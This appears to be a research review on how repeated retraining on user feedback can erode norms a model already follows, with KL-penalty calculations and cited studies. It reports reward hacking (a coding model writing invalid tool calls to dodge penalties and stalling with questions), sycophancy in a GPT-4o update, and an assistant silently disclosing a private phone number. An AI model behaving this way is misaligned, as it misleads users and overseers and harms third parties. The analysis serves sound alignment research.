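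Retraining can weaken a behaviour even when the new reward doesn't favour violations. Suppose developers start with a model that breaks the privacy norm in 10% of relevant answers, and train it with a reward that scores violations 1 point lower. At β = 0.2, the rate falls to about 0.07%. For the next version, they return to the same starting model but give equal weight to the old reward and a new one that doesn't depend on privacy. The penalty is now half a point, and the new version violates the norm in 0.9% of relevant answers, 12 times as often as the version it replaces.

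If training had instead continued from the released model, with that model as the reference, half a point of penalty would have pushed its violation rate below 0.07%. With this setup, the rate rises only if the new reward favours violations strongly enough to outweigh the old one. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, so the calculation with a fresh start is probably closer to its practice. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so its new reward may have favoured violations rather than being neutral.

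### Answers that nobody scores

Developers leave some answers out of training on purpose, so those answers are not penalised. The best-studied example is in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where developers set a maximum length and cut off answers that reach it. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a reinforcement learning method of the same name, warns that penalising these truncated answers adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long. One of its solutions is to leave truncated answers out of the training update.

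An answer left out in this way has an advantage of zero, while a wrong answer that finishes in time has a negative one. On a hard problem, running over the limit is therefore better than finishing with a wrong answer. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that when developers excluded more of the cut-off answers, output length grew faster and settled closer to the limit. Excluding 30% of them made length grow about as fast as excluding them all.

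Other results depend on the length limit. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, also found that excluding cut-off answers led to longer answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the exclusion helped at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but at about 32,000 the model trained without it wrote shorter answers and performed better. *DAPO* also proposes an alternative, a penalty that increases gradually as an answer gets too long.

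Something similar could happen with privacy if a filter removed every answer containing a phone number before scoring. The filter would keep Dan's number away from annotators, but it would also prevent disclosures from being penalised, while stiff refusals would still lose reward. This is an inference from the work on length, where models often reached the limit. A model that satisfies a privacy norm, however, would seldom give an answer that the filter removes.

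DPO has a related weakness. Lambert notes that it often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, but lowers the rejected one more. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must become more likely, and they may include kinds that appear nowhere in the data. Some researchers think this makes behaviour absent from the data more common, but Lambert says the practical effect is not well known.

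### When violations return to the data

A norm can erode when the feedback data lack contrasts, which are pairs where one answer follows the norm and the other violates it, but erosion makes these pairs more common. If a model violates a norm at rate *v* and developers draw two answers independently, the share of pairs with a contrast is 2*v*(1 − *v*). At a violation rate of 0.1%, this is 0.2% of pairs. At 13%, the rate in the table for β = 0.2, it is about 22%, so 10,000 relevant comparisons would contain over 2,200 contrasts instead of 20. The standard error of the norm's weight would then be less than a tenth of its value at the 0.1% rate.

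Suppose people notice the disclosures and mind them, so the next reward model learns the full weight of 5. Disclosures still gain 1 point for completeness, so they score 4 points below compliant answers. At β = 0.2, retraining multiplies the odds of a disclosure by exp(−20), which practically eliminates disclosures. The feedback then no longer contains the contrasts either.

If the developers train each reward model only on fresh feedback, the next one again gives the norm no weight and scores disclosures 1 point higher. When each release is the reference for the next, the odds of disclosure grow by a factor of exp(5) each time, and after four such releases the disclosure rate is back to 13%. For a norm whose violations people can see, the model therefore predicts cycles of loss and repair, with several apparently good releases between failures.

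This is a prediction from a very simple model, not an observation, and the timing depends on the model's assumptions. It assumes that 20 contrasts in 10,000 comparisons are too few to influence the reward model. But they might be enough to teach the reward model the necessary 1-point penalty, in which case repair would begin long before the rate reached 13%. Keeping old comparisons in the training data, as Meta does, would also preserve the contrasts from the bad release and could end the cycle.

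There is better evidence that repair can be quick. Guo and colleagues restored refusals in their damaged models with a few safety examples. They also halved the share of unsafe answers without any training, by starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase. Huang and colleagues found that models whose alignment had weakened relearned it faster than they had first learned it, in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment.

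A similar problem occurs in adaptive control, where a controller keeps re-estimating the properties of the system it runs. When the data contain little information about a property, its estimate can drift without any visible effect. The next informative input then causes a sudden error, which engineers call bursting. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) reproduces this in a small example and prevents it by pulling the estimate towards a fixed earlier value, much as a KL penalty pulls a model towards a fixed reference model.

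*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that the estimates converge and bursting doesn't occur under persistent excitation, which means that the data vary in every relevant direction within each period of some fixed length. Comparisons between answers that all follow a norm don't meet this condition, because the answers never differ in whether they follow it. But the paper also stresses that a controller can perform well without persistent excitation, so uninformative data allow drift but don't make it inevitable.

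Repair through feedback also depends on people noticing the violation. The assistant that entered Dan's private number in a public complaint form didn't tell the user. About 22% of pairs may contain one answer with this violation and one without, but people see only that the first seems to have done more. If it appears 1 point better, they prefer it 73% of the time. The next reward model therefore learns to favour the violation, and retraining multiplies its odds by exp(5) again. On these assumptions, the rate of a hidden violation rises from 0.1% to 13% and then to 96% in two releases.

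Many violations fall between these extremes because only some people notice them. In this example, people who notice the violation prefer the compliant answer 98% of the time, and people who don't notice it prefer that answer 27% of the time. The compliant answer wins most comparisons only if at least 32% of people notice. Below that share, adding more contrasts gives the reward model stronger evidence that the violating answer is better.

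Retraining may weaken a behaviour that wins most comparisons if the strength of people's preference varies between kinds of comparison. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't has the same sign as the average log-odds of people choosing the answers that show it. Suppose people prefer the compliant answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 2% in the tenth, where the user badly wants the information. The compliant answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds slightly favour the violation.

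## What has happened when models were retrained on their own feedback?

Developers have described models that lost a skill or a good habit during retraining, and others that kept improving over many rounds. Most of these accounts measure overall quality or a fault that somebody had already noticed. Only one comes close to measuring how often a model violated a norm it already followed, before and after training on users' reactions, and its test was too small to detect a doubling of the violation rate.

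### A lost skill and a lost habit

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model on people's preferences. According to *Llama 2* (2023), in the early rounds the newest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the developers fine-tuned the next version on the highest-scoring answer, a method called rejection sampling. Up to the third version, they fine-tuned each version only on answers from the one before it.

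The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. The developers started each version afresh from the base model, so in this stage the third version could learn only from the second version's best answers. If rhyme had little effect on the reward model's scores, those answers may have included few good rhymes. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions, a form of replay. They report that this solved the problem, but they judged the rhymes by reading them and published no figures.

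The makers of ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, used supervised training to teach it to give its name when someone asked who it was. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that after preference training it called itself "an AI assistant" instead. It also became worse at producing valid JSON, a format that lets other software read its answers.

They think the preference training data may have differed too much from the supervised training data, or the reward model may have been unable to judge such fine details. Their choice of prompts could also have contributed. Before training, they had the model write several answers to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all the answers earned nearly the same reward. A model that always gives its name correctly would earn nearly the same reward for every answer to a question about its identity, so they may well have dropped those questions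 from the training set.

The model's name for itself changed even though training already included a KL penalty, so Hou and colleagues added a second term that trains the model to reproduce a small set of human-annotated answers to particular tasks. They don't report how often the model got its name wrong before or after they added this term.

Both teams noticed the loss informally. ChatGLM getting its own name wrong is the closer parallel to losing a norm the model already satisfied, because giving the right name is a habit rather than a skill like rhyming, and the preference data probably never covered it. This suggests that training on other prompts can change a behaviour that isn't in the data. One anecdote isn't enough to establish how common this is, and a developer is much more likely to notice a chatbot getting its own name wrong than a small rise in privacy violations.

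### Users' reactions as a reward

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a model getting worse after its developers trained it on users' reactions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

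The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI partly blames for weakening the reward against sycophancy. It also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI released the update based on the A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

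The feedback in this case contained contrasts relevant to the norm against sycophancy, but some of the labels favoured the wrong answer because people gave flattery a thumbs up. The episode therefore fits two routes to erosion, a reward that favours violations and a protective reward that counts for less. How much each contributed is unclear, because OpenAI has not published results for the same update without the thumbs reward. It also has not published how often the model gave sycophantic answers before the update. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the earlier version may not have satisfied this norm either.

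A Meta experiment gives much firmer evidence about what happens when developers add users' reactions to the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love reactions, the heart emojis that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, and used its prediction as a reward.

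They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, and the same safety reward, weighted 0.3. Only the weight on the Love reward differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
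| Helpfulness score, compared with no Love reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases in Love reactions are somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller one runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have written several. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from the users in the live test. Even so, the version that received Love reactions most often also lost the most helpfulness, so it would have won an A/B test judged only on those reactions.

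People tend to send a heart when a conversation ends on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts at the higher weight made goodbyes nearly four times as common. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

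This is good evidence that a reward can multiply a behaviour that starts below 1%, even with a KL penalty. A rare violation that users liked could presumably grow the same way. But the data contained plenty of goodbyes for the classifier to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to a behaviour missing from the data.

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both Love weights. The classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart in reply to one. Filtering its training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset these low scores. But each reward had its own prompts, and the safety reward scored only answers to deliberately harmful ones. The Love reward alone might therefore have scored answers to an ordinary request for a neighbour's phone number.

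The paper gives no rate of unsafe answers, so the fall in the safety score could reflect many new violations or a slight change in tone. If safety had suffered only because its share of the total weight shrank, from 30% to 27% and then 23%, the score should have fallen further at the higher Love weight. It fell by a similar amount at both weights, which suggests that the cause is more complicated or that the measurement is too noisy to show the difference.

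### Loopholes and side effects

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test in which retraining Cursor's coding model, Composer 1.5, every five hours improved it on three measures. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The report gives no margins of error, but all three changes are improvements, and they were measured on people doing real work.

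The same training also produced two faults. One involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in a precise format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so an invalid call avoided the negative reward that a valid but unsuccessful attempt could receive. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

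Of the deployed cases, this one most closely matches a predicted route to erosion. A capable coding model presumably writes valid tool calls nearly all the time, so it probably already came close to satisfying this norm. The developers left invalid calls unscored while penalising other failures, which was enough to weaken the norm even if no user preferred invalid calls. The direction of the effect seems clear, but its size is unknown because Jackson and colleagues don't say how common invalid calls became.

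The other fault concerned the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, so the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

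Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people with work to finish will object, and each attempted exploit then serves as a bug report. This is reasonable for failures that programmers can see. In both of these cases, Cursor could also easily count the invalid calls and edits. It would have had more trouble noticing if Composer had started copying a customer's private details into a test file, especially if the test passed.

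A reward can also affect behaviour where the developers never meant it to apply. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and one reward in its training gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that these mentions then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained the creature words. By then the company had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

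The goblin case shows a habit spreading between settings, and from one model to the next, in one of the most widely used AI products. It doesn't show user feedback eroding a norm, because mentioning goblins is harmless and the reward that favoured it was meant for a particular personality. The need to filter the data also suggests that developers who replay a model's earlier answers in training may pass on its bad habits along with its good ones. OpenAI could measure the goblin habit by searching for a word, but no single word identifies answers that reveal too much about someone.

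### Forgetting during a single run

Deployed systems change in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a behaviour disappeared. Shen and colleagues kept the set of training tasks fixed and studied what models lost during training. They call this loss "endogenous forgetting" because it comes from the training process itself.

To measure this, they let *m*(*q*, *t*) be the model's success rate on problem *q* at checkpoint *t*, and *m*\*(*q*, *t*) its best success rate on that problem so far. They then average two quantities over all the problems:

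$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)\big], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)\big]$$

The overall improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss, so a model's average can rise while it gets worse at many individual problems.

In one experiment, Shen and colleagues recorded the successful answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned two fresh copies of the starting model on the same answers, one in the original order and the other in random order. They did this for six combinations of model and task, covering logic puzzles, mathematics and coding.

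The original order caused more unrecovered loss than random order in all six cases, so a model can forget more simply because of the order in which its own successes arrive. With a small Llama model on coding, for example, the loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 in random order, and the final success rates were 53.2% and 57.0%. However, the original order produced a larger attained gain every time and a better final success rate in two of the six cases.

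Shen and colleagues tested whether the forgetting came from the lack of a training signal in groups where every answer succeeds. They put the answers from those groups back into the fine-tuning data, and similar forgetting still occurred. Restoring the missing signal may therefore not be enough to protect a norm the model already follows.

Random order is impossible in live training because it would require answers the model hasn't written yet. Shen and colleagues therefore tested replay. They stored correct answers during reinforcement learning and added a small term to the objective to keep those answers probable. The table shows four of their eight comparisons, with gains and losses in percentage points. A cryptarithm is a puzzle in which letters stand for digits.

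| Task and model | Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4% |
| | With replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3% |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 92.6 | 5.7 | 93.4% |
| | With replay | 92.6 | 2.4 | 96.6% |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5% |
| | With replay | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6% |
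| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8% |
| | With replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6% |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was cryptarithm, where standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps. The model no longer produced any correct answers to some problems it could once solve, so it got no signal from which to relearn them. Replay preserved that signal and nearly doubled the final success rate.

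Replay also preserved the ability to solve a problem at least occasionally. The small Llama model solved 42.7% of test problems at least once in 64 attempts after standard training on mathematics, and 57.8% after training with replay. A KL penalty helped less than replay on mathematics. On coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem it would ever solve, the penalty preserved most of that ability. A satisfied norm is more like the coding case, because the reference model already follows it.

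These experiments did not measure whether models followed norms. The rewards came from an automatic checker rather than from people, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The loss was greatest on problems that the model had rarely solved to begin with, whereas compliance with a satisfied norm starts near 100%, so there is good reason to expect much less forgetting of norms. But a loss that looks small in mathematics could be serious for a norm. If compliance fell from 99.9% to 98.9%, the violation rate would rise elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

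The measure probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. It compares the current success rate with the best of many noisy estimates, so even a model that never changed would appear to have lost a little. The noise should affect both standard training and replay, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

This form of replay would also need changing before it could protect a satisfied norm. Shen and colleagues weight each stored problem for replay by its most recently observed failure rate, which is zero if all the answers in the last group were correct. That would nearly always happen for a prompt where a satisfied norm applies, so the model would almost never revisit it. To protect the norm, developers would have to reserve a share of the replay for it, however well the model was doing.

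### Repeated rounds that helped

Retraining on feedback does not generally make models worse with each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds of feedback. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it.

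The researchers were looking for overoptimisation, where the small reward model's scores keep rising but the judge's scores stop improving or fall. It was severe in the first round, when the judge's average score dropped below zero once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance, however they combined the comparisons from different rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

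Repeated rounds help because each new set of comparisons includes the kinds of answer that the previous reward model overrated, so the judge can correct those ratings. Retraining could correct violations in the same way when they reappear in the data. In this study, though, the judge labelled every pair by the same standard that the researchers used to score the final model. Users, by contrast, might not notice a violation, or might prefer it.

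The researchers also found that training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original supervised version each round was safest. When they instead continued from the latest version, the model did not recover from early overoptimisation, and the judge's average score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Some of the small shopping models in Kongsilp's nightly retraining study similarly failed to recover.

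Cursor appears to continue training from its current model, since each cycle adjusts the existing weights, so this result could be a warning for such fast loops. But the language model in the experiment had only 410 million parameters, and the researchers deliberately optimised it very hard.

Wolf and colleagues tracked only overall reward, so a rare norm could have eroded without noticeably affecting their results. They did find that as the model moved further from its starting point, the full spread of the small reward model's scores diverged from that of the judge's scores in a way the averages did not show. Their results are strong evidence against a general decline in quality, at least when developers restart from the original model and keep old comparisons, but provide little evidence about individual norms.

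Meta's character chat models have made similar progress in a real product. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, looks like a case of overoptimisation. The reward model rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign, and the next three versions improved engagement again. Meta fine-tunes each version from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so the next version doesn't start from a bad release's weights.

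Over the whole project, repeated retraining cut the share of answers that violated a user's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%. However, the models often violated instructions at the start, and Meta paid annotators to provoke violations and label them. The result shows what retraining can do for a norm when the data contain many contrasts between answers that follow it and answers that violate it.

Training on complaints can also improve a model. In DRIFT, Wang and colleagues used replies that had dissatisfied WildChat users as the rejected answers for DPO. In each round, the model being trained was shown the complaint and wrote a new reply, which became the chosen answer. After two rounds, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed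 competitor, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%.

Part of that second gain came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. But the improvement lasted over five rounds, with the WildBench score climbing to 52.5 in the fourth and slipping only to 51.2 in the fifth. A Gemma model gained about one point in the first round and lost nearly all of it in the second.

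Another method in the same comparison, SPIN, did much worse. It trains the model to prefer replies that users had praised over its own, and after two rounds the Qwen model's WildBench score had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reusing a fixed set of praised replies that became stale. Another cause may be that the replies came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, some of them probably weaker than Qwen. GPT-3.5, for instance, scores only 30 on WildBench. DRIFT is also not strictly an example of a model learning from its own feedback, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT.

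Wang and colleagues also ran a safety test, the closest any of these studies came to measuring a norm the models already satisfied. They tested how often the models could be led to comply with harmful requests from AdvBench. The attack success rate was 0.01 before training, 0.02 after one round of DRIFT and 0.01 after two. Average toxicity, on a separate scale from 1 to 5, went from 1.56 to 1.54 and then 1.58. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on complaints did not make the models less safe.

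Wang and colleagues label the attack success rates as percentages, but AdvBench has only 520 requests, so even one success would be about 0.2%. The figures are probably fractions, which would make them 1%, 2% and 1%. The models would then have complied with roughly 5, 10 and 5 requests, and chance could easily explain the difference. They would have needed about 2,300 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The test does rule out a collapse in refusals like the one others have seen after fine-tuning on harmless examples. SPIN didn't raise the attack success rate after two rounds either, although the Qwen model lost more than a fifth of its WildBench score, so a model can get much worse in general without losing its refusals.

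## How well does keeping the new model close to the old one protect unmentioned behaviour?

When the feedback never mentions privacy, only the KL penalty in the standard training objective discourages an assistant from disclosing Dan's number. How well this works depends mostly on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for disclosing, and on which earlier model is the reference.

### What a rise in violations costs

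At β = 0.2, a 1-point reward advantage for disclosures raises their rate from 0.1% to about 13% of the answers where the norm applies. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is:

$$0.13\,\ln\frac{0.13}{0.001} \;+\; 0.87\,\ln\frac{0.87}{0.999} \;\approx\; 0.51$$

The change is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. The penalty is this amount multiplied by β, so it reduces the reward by about 0.10 points per answer, while the extra disclosures add about 0.13. The penalty limits how far the disclosure rate rises, but a moderate rise still increases the total reward.

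Those figures cover only the affected prompts, but developers average the penalty over all training prompts. If the privacy norm applies to 1% of them, the average penalty is about 0.005 nats. Even an assistant that disclosed private details every time would add only 0.07 nats. Ordinary training moves a model much further. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on three tasks with reinforcement learning and measured KL divergences of 0.4 to 71 between the models before and after. A developer who watched only the average would probably not notice the disclosures.

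Averaging alone doesn't weaken the penalty, because it shrinks the reward from disclosures by the same factor. If training could set the answers to each prompt separately, the disclosure rate would be the same whether the norm applied to 1% of prompts or to all of them. But prompts share parameters, so a change that makes ordinary answers slightly better could also raise the disclosure rate to 13%. At β = 0.2, the penalty for that side effect averages about 0.001 points of reward. Training favours the change if it improves the average answer by more than that, even when disclosures themselves bring no reward. If none of the training prompts involves private details, the side effect incurs no penalty.

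### Resetting the reference model

Developers who retrain repeatedly have to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with each new release. Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β). If each release becomes the next reference and the learned reward stays the same, these factors multiply. After five rounds at β = 1:

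$$\pi_5 \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\big(e^{r}\big)^5 \;=\; \pi_0\, e^{5r} \;=\; \pi_0\, e^{r/0.2}$$

Five cautious rounds therefore produce the same model as one aggressive round at β = 0.2. With a 1-point advantage for disclosures, the rate rises as follows, with KL divergences in nats on the affected prompts:

| Round | Disclosure rate | KL from the previous release | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
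| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.019 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.044 | 0.51 |

The five steps add up to only 0.07 nats, about a seventh of the distance from the original model. A developer who compared each release only with the previous one would see five small changes.

Keeping the original model as the reference would hold the rate at 0.27% however many rounds followed. It would also limit the improvements developers want, which is a good reason to update the reference. Meta's running average of earlier checkpoints is a compromise between keeping the original and updating it. Developers can also train against a recent reference and still compare every release with an old one, on prompts where the norm applies.

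The calculation assumes that every round uses the same reward and trains until it reaches the ideal result. If the rewards differ, their sum replaces 5*r*. A steady bias towards disclosures then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random errors partly cancel. After 25 rounds, random errors of 1 point in either direction would typically add up to about 5 points, while a steady bias of 1 point would add up to 25. A reward model's bias towards complete answers is probably steady. But a fast loop such as Cursor's five-hour cycle probably stops well short of the ideal result each time, so counting releases would overestimate how far the model has moved.

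### What limits forgetting

Reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's other abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by imitating given answers and others through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, truthfulness and coding. The models trained with GRPO improved at the new task with hardly any change in their benchmark scores, while the scores of those trained by imitation fell a lot, especially when the new task was mathematics.

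To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network, which they could train to completion many times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many different ways. They then trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic function of the KL divergence between the old and new networks on the digit images explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71%.

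If forgetting depends on KL distance, training a model to imitate correct answers should also cause little forgetting, provided those answers are close to what the model already says. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct digit labels were closest to the network's existing predictions and trained it to imitate them. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

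Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own answers. If developers sample from a model and keep only the correct answers, the result is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. They prove that a standard form of reinforcement learning ends at a similar solution under certain conditions. They say they don't know why a larger KL distance on a new task should damage old abilities.

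Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data but a different one about KL distance. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics, and on two safety datasets. Imitating a larger model's answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on these other tests by 28 to 39 percentage points, depending on what it was learning. GRPO lowered it by at most 3.4 points.

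Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to how much models forgot, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Fresh data mattered more. Models that imitated correct answers they had written before training still forgot a lot, but Qwen models forgot little or nothing when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and imitated the correct ones.

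Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple simulation in which the probability distribution over the model's answers has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation stretches the new peak to cover the target and takes probability away from the old one. Reinforcement learning moves the new peak towards the target and leaves the old one mostly unchanged, but it also starts to cause forgetting when the target is very far away.

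Both papers therefore favour on-policy data, and neither finds that an explicit penalty is the main protection. They disagree about whether KL distance predicts forgetting in general. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across all their models, methods and tasks. A small Qwen model that imitated its own earlier answers to knowledge questions lost 14 points on other tasks at a KL divergence of 3. The same model lost only 0.9 points after learning arithmetic with GRPO, at a divergence of 35. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks, since arithmetic moved every model much further than knowledge questions did. On any single task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two imitation methods, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting, even on the same task, so KL distance seems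 to be a useful warning of forgetting but not a fully reliable predictor.

Closeness to the old model is probably an even weaker guide for rare violations. The measure in *RL's Razor* averages over the old model's answers, so it gives little weight to answers that the old model almost never gave. A rise in disclosures from 0.1% to 13% would add only 0.13 nats, compared with 0.51 under the usual penalty. The benchmarks are also too coarse. The larger Qwen model lost only 0.2 points after GRPO training on knowledge questions, but a 0.2-point fall in compliance would triple a violation rate of 0.1%.

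The rewards in these experiments also didn't obviously favour violations. On-policy data limit accidental damage, but they don't stop training from reinforcing a rare answer that scores well. If an automatic checker passed an answer only when it contained Dan's number, even the always-passing model closest to the old one would disclose the number every time.

The evidence for the penalty is weaker in supervised fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model went along with. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original aligned model changed this rate from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 16.6% to 17.8% for Qwen3. A stronger penalty might have reduced the rate more, but the models would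 presumably have learned the new tasks less well.

### Where the comparisons come from

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how well RLHF serves users who disagree with one another. It measures distortion, the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness RLHF achieves, so 1 is perfect. It proves that, with a KL constraint, distortion can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more closely.

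In the example behind this proof, the reference model gives answers *a* and *b* equally often and almost never gives a third answer, *c*. The constraint is just loose enough for the new model to settle on either *a* or *b*. But the comparisons come from a very different mix of answers, which makes *b* look better than *a*, although *a* is far more useful on average. RLHF therefore trains the model to settle on *b*, and the constraint keeps it from switching to *c*.

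*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch, not from RLHF in general. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range. Let *B* be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to *B* times the sharpness of people's choices. When the comparisons come from the reference model itself, distortion grows only in proportion to the sharpness, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

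This is a reason to reset the reference model, since deployment feedback comes from the latest release. But resetting lets small rises in violations accumulate, so developers have to weigh one risk against the other.

Contrasts that developers create on purpose also widen the mismatch. If half the answers in the comparisons disclosed something and the reference model did so once in 1,000 answers, *B* would be at least ln 500, about 6.2. This is not a strong reason to avoid such contrasts, because the results are worst-case bounds, so a larger *B* allows more harm without making it likely. The contrasts also supply information about the norm that on-policy data lack. The theory measures only usefulness to users, so it would leave out harm to Dan.

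### Protecting chosen behaviours

Researchers have tested several more targeted methods, mostly on refusals of harmful requests. The table gives one result for each method, showing how often harmful requests led to harmful answers after further training on harmless data. The top two rows come from the same experiment and can be compared with each other. The other rows come from different tests, so their figures can be compared only within a row.

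| Method | Model and further training | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying stored safety examples | Llama 2 7B, school mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Projecting updates away from protected directions | Llama 2 7B, school mathematics | 66.0% | 0.9% |
| Selecting training examples by gradient | Qwen2.5 7B, four datasets in turn | 36.7% | 10.2% |
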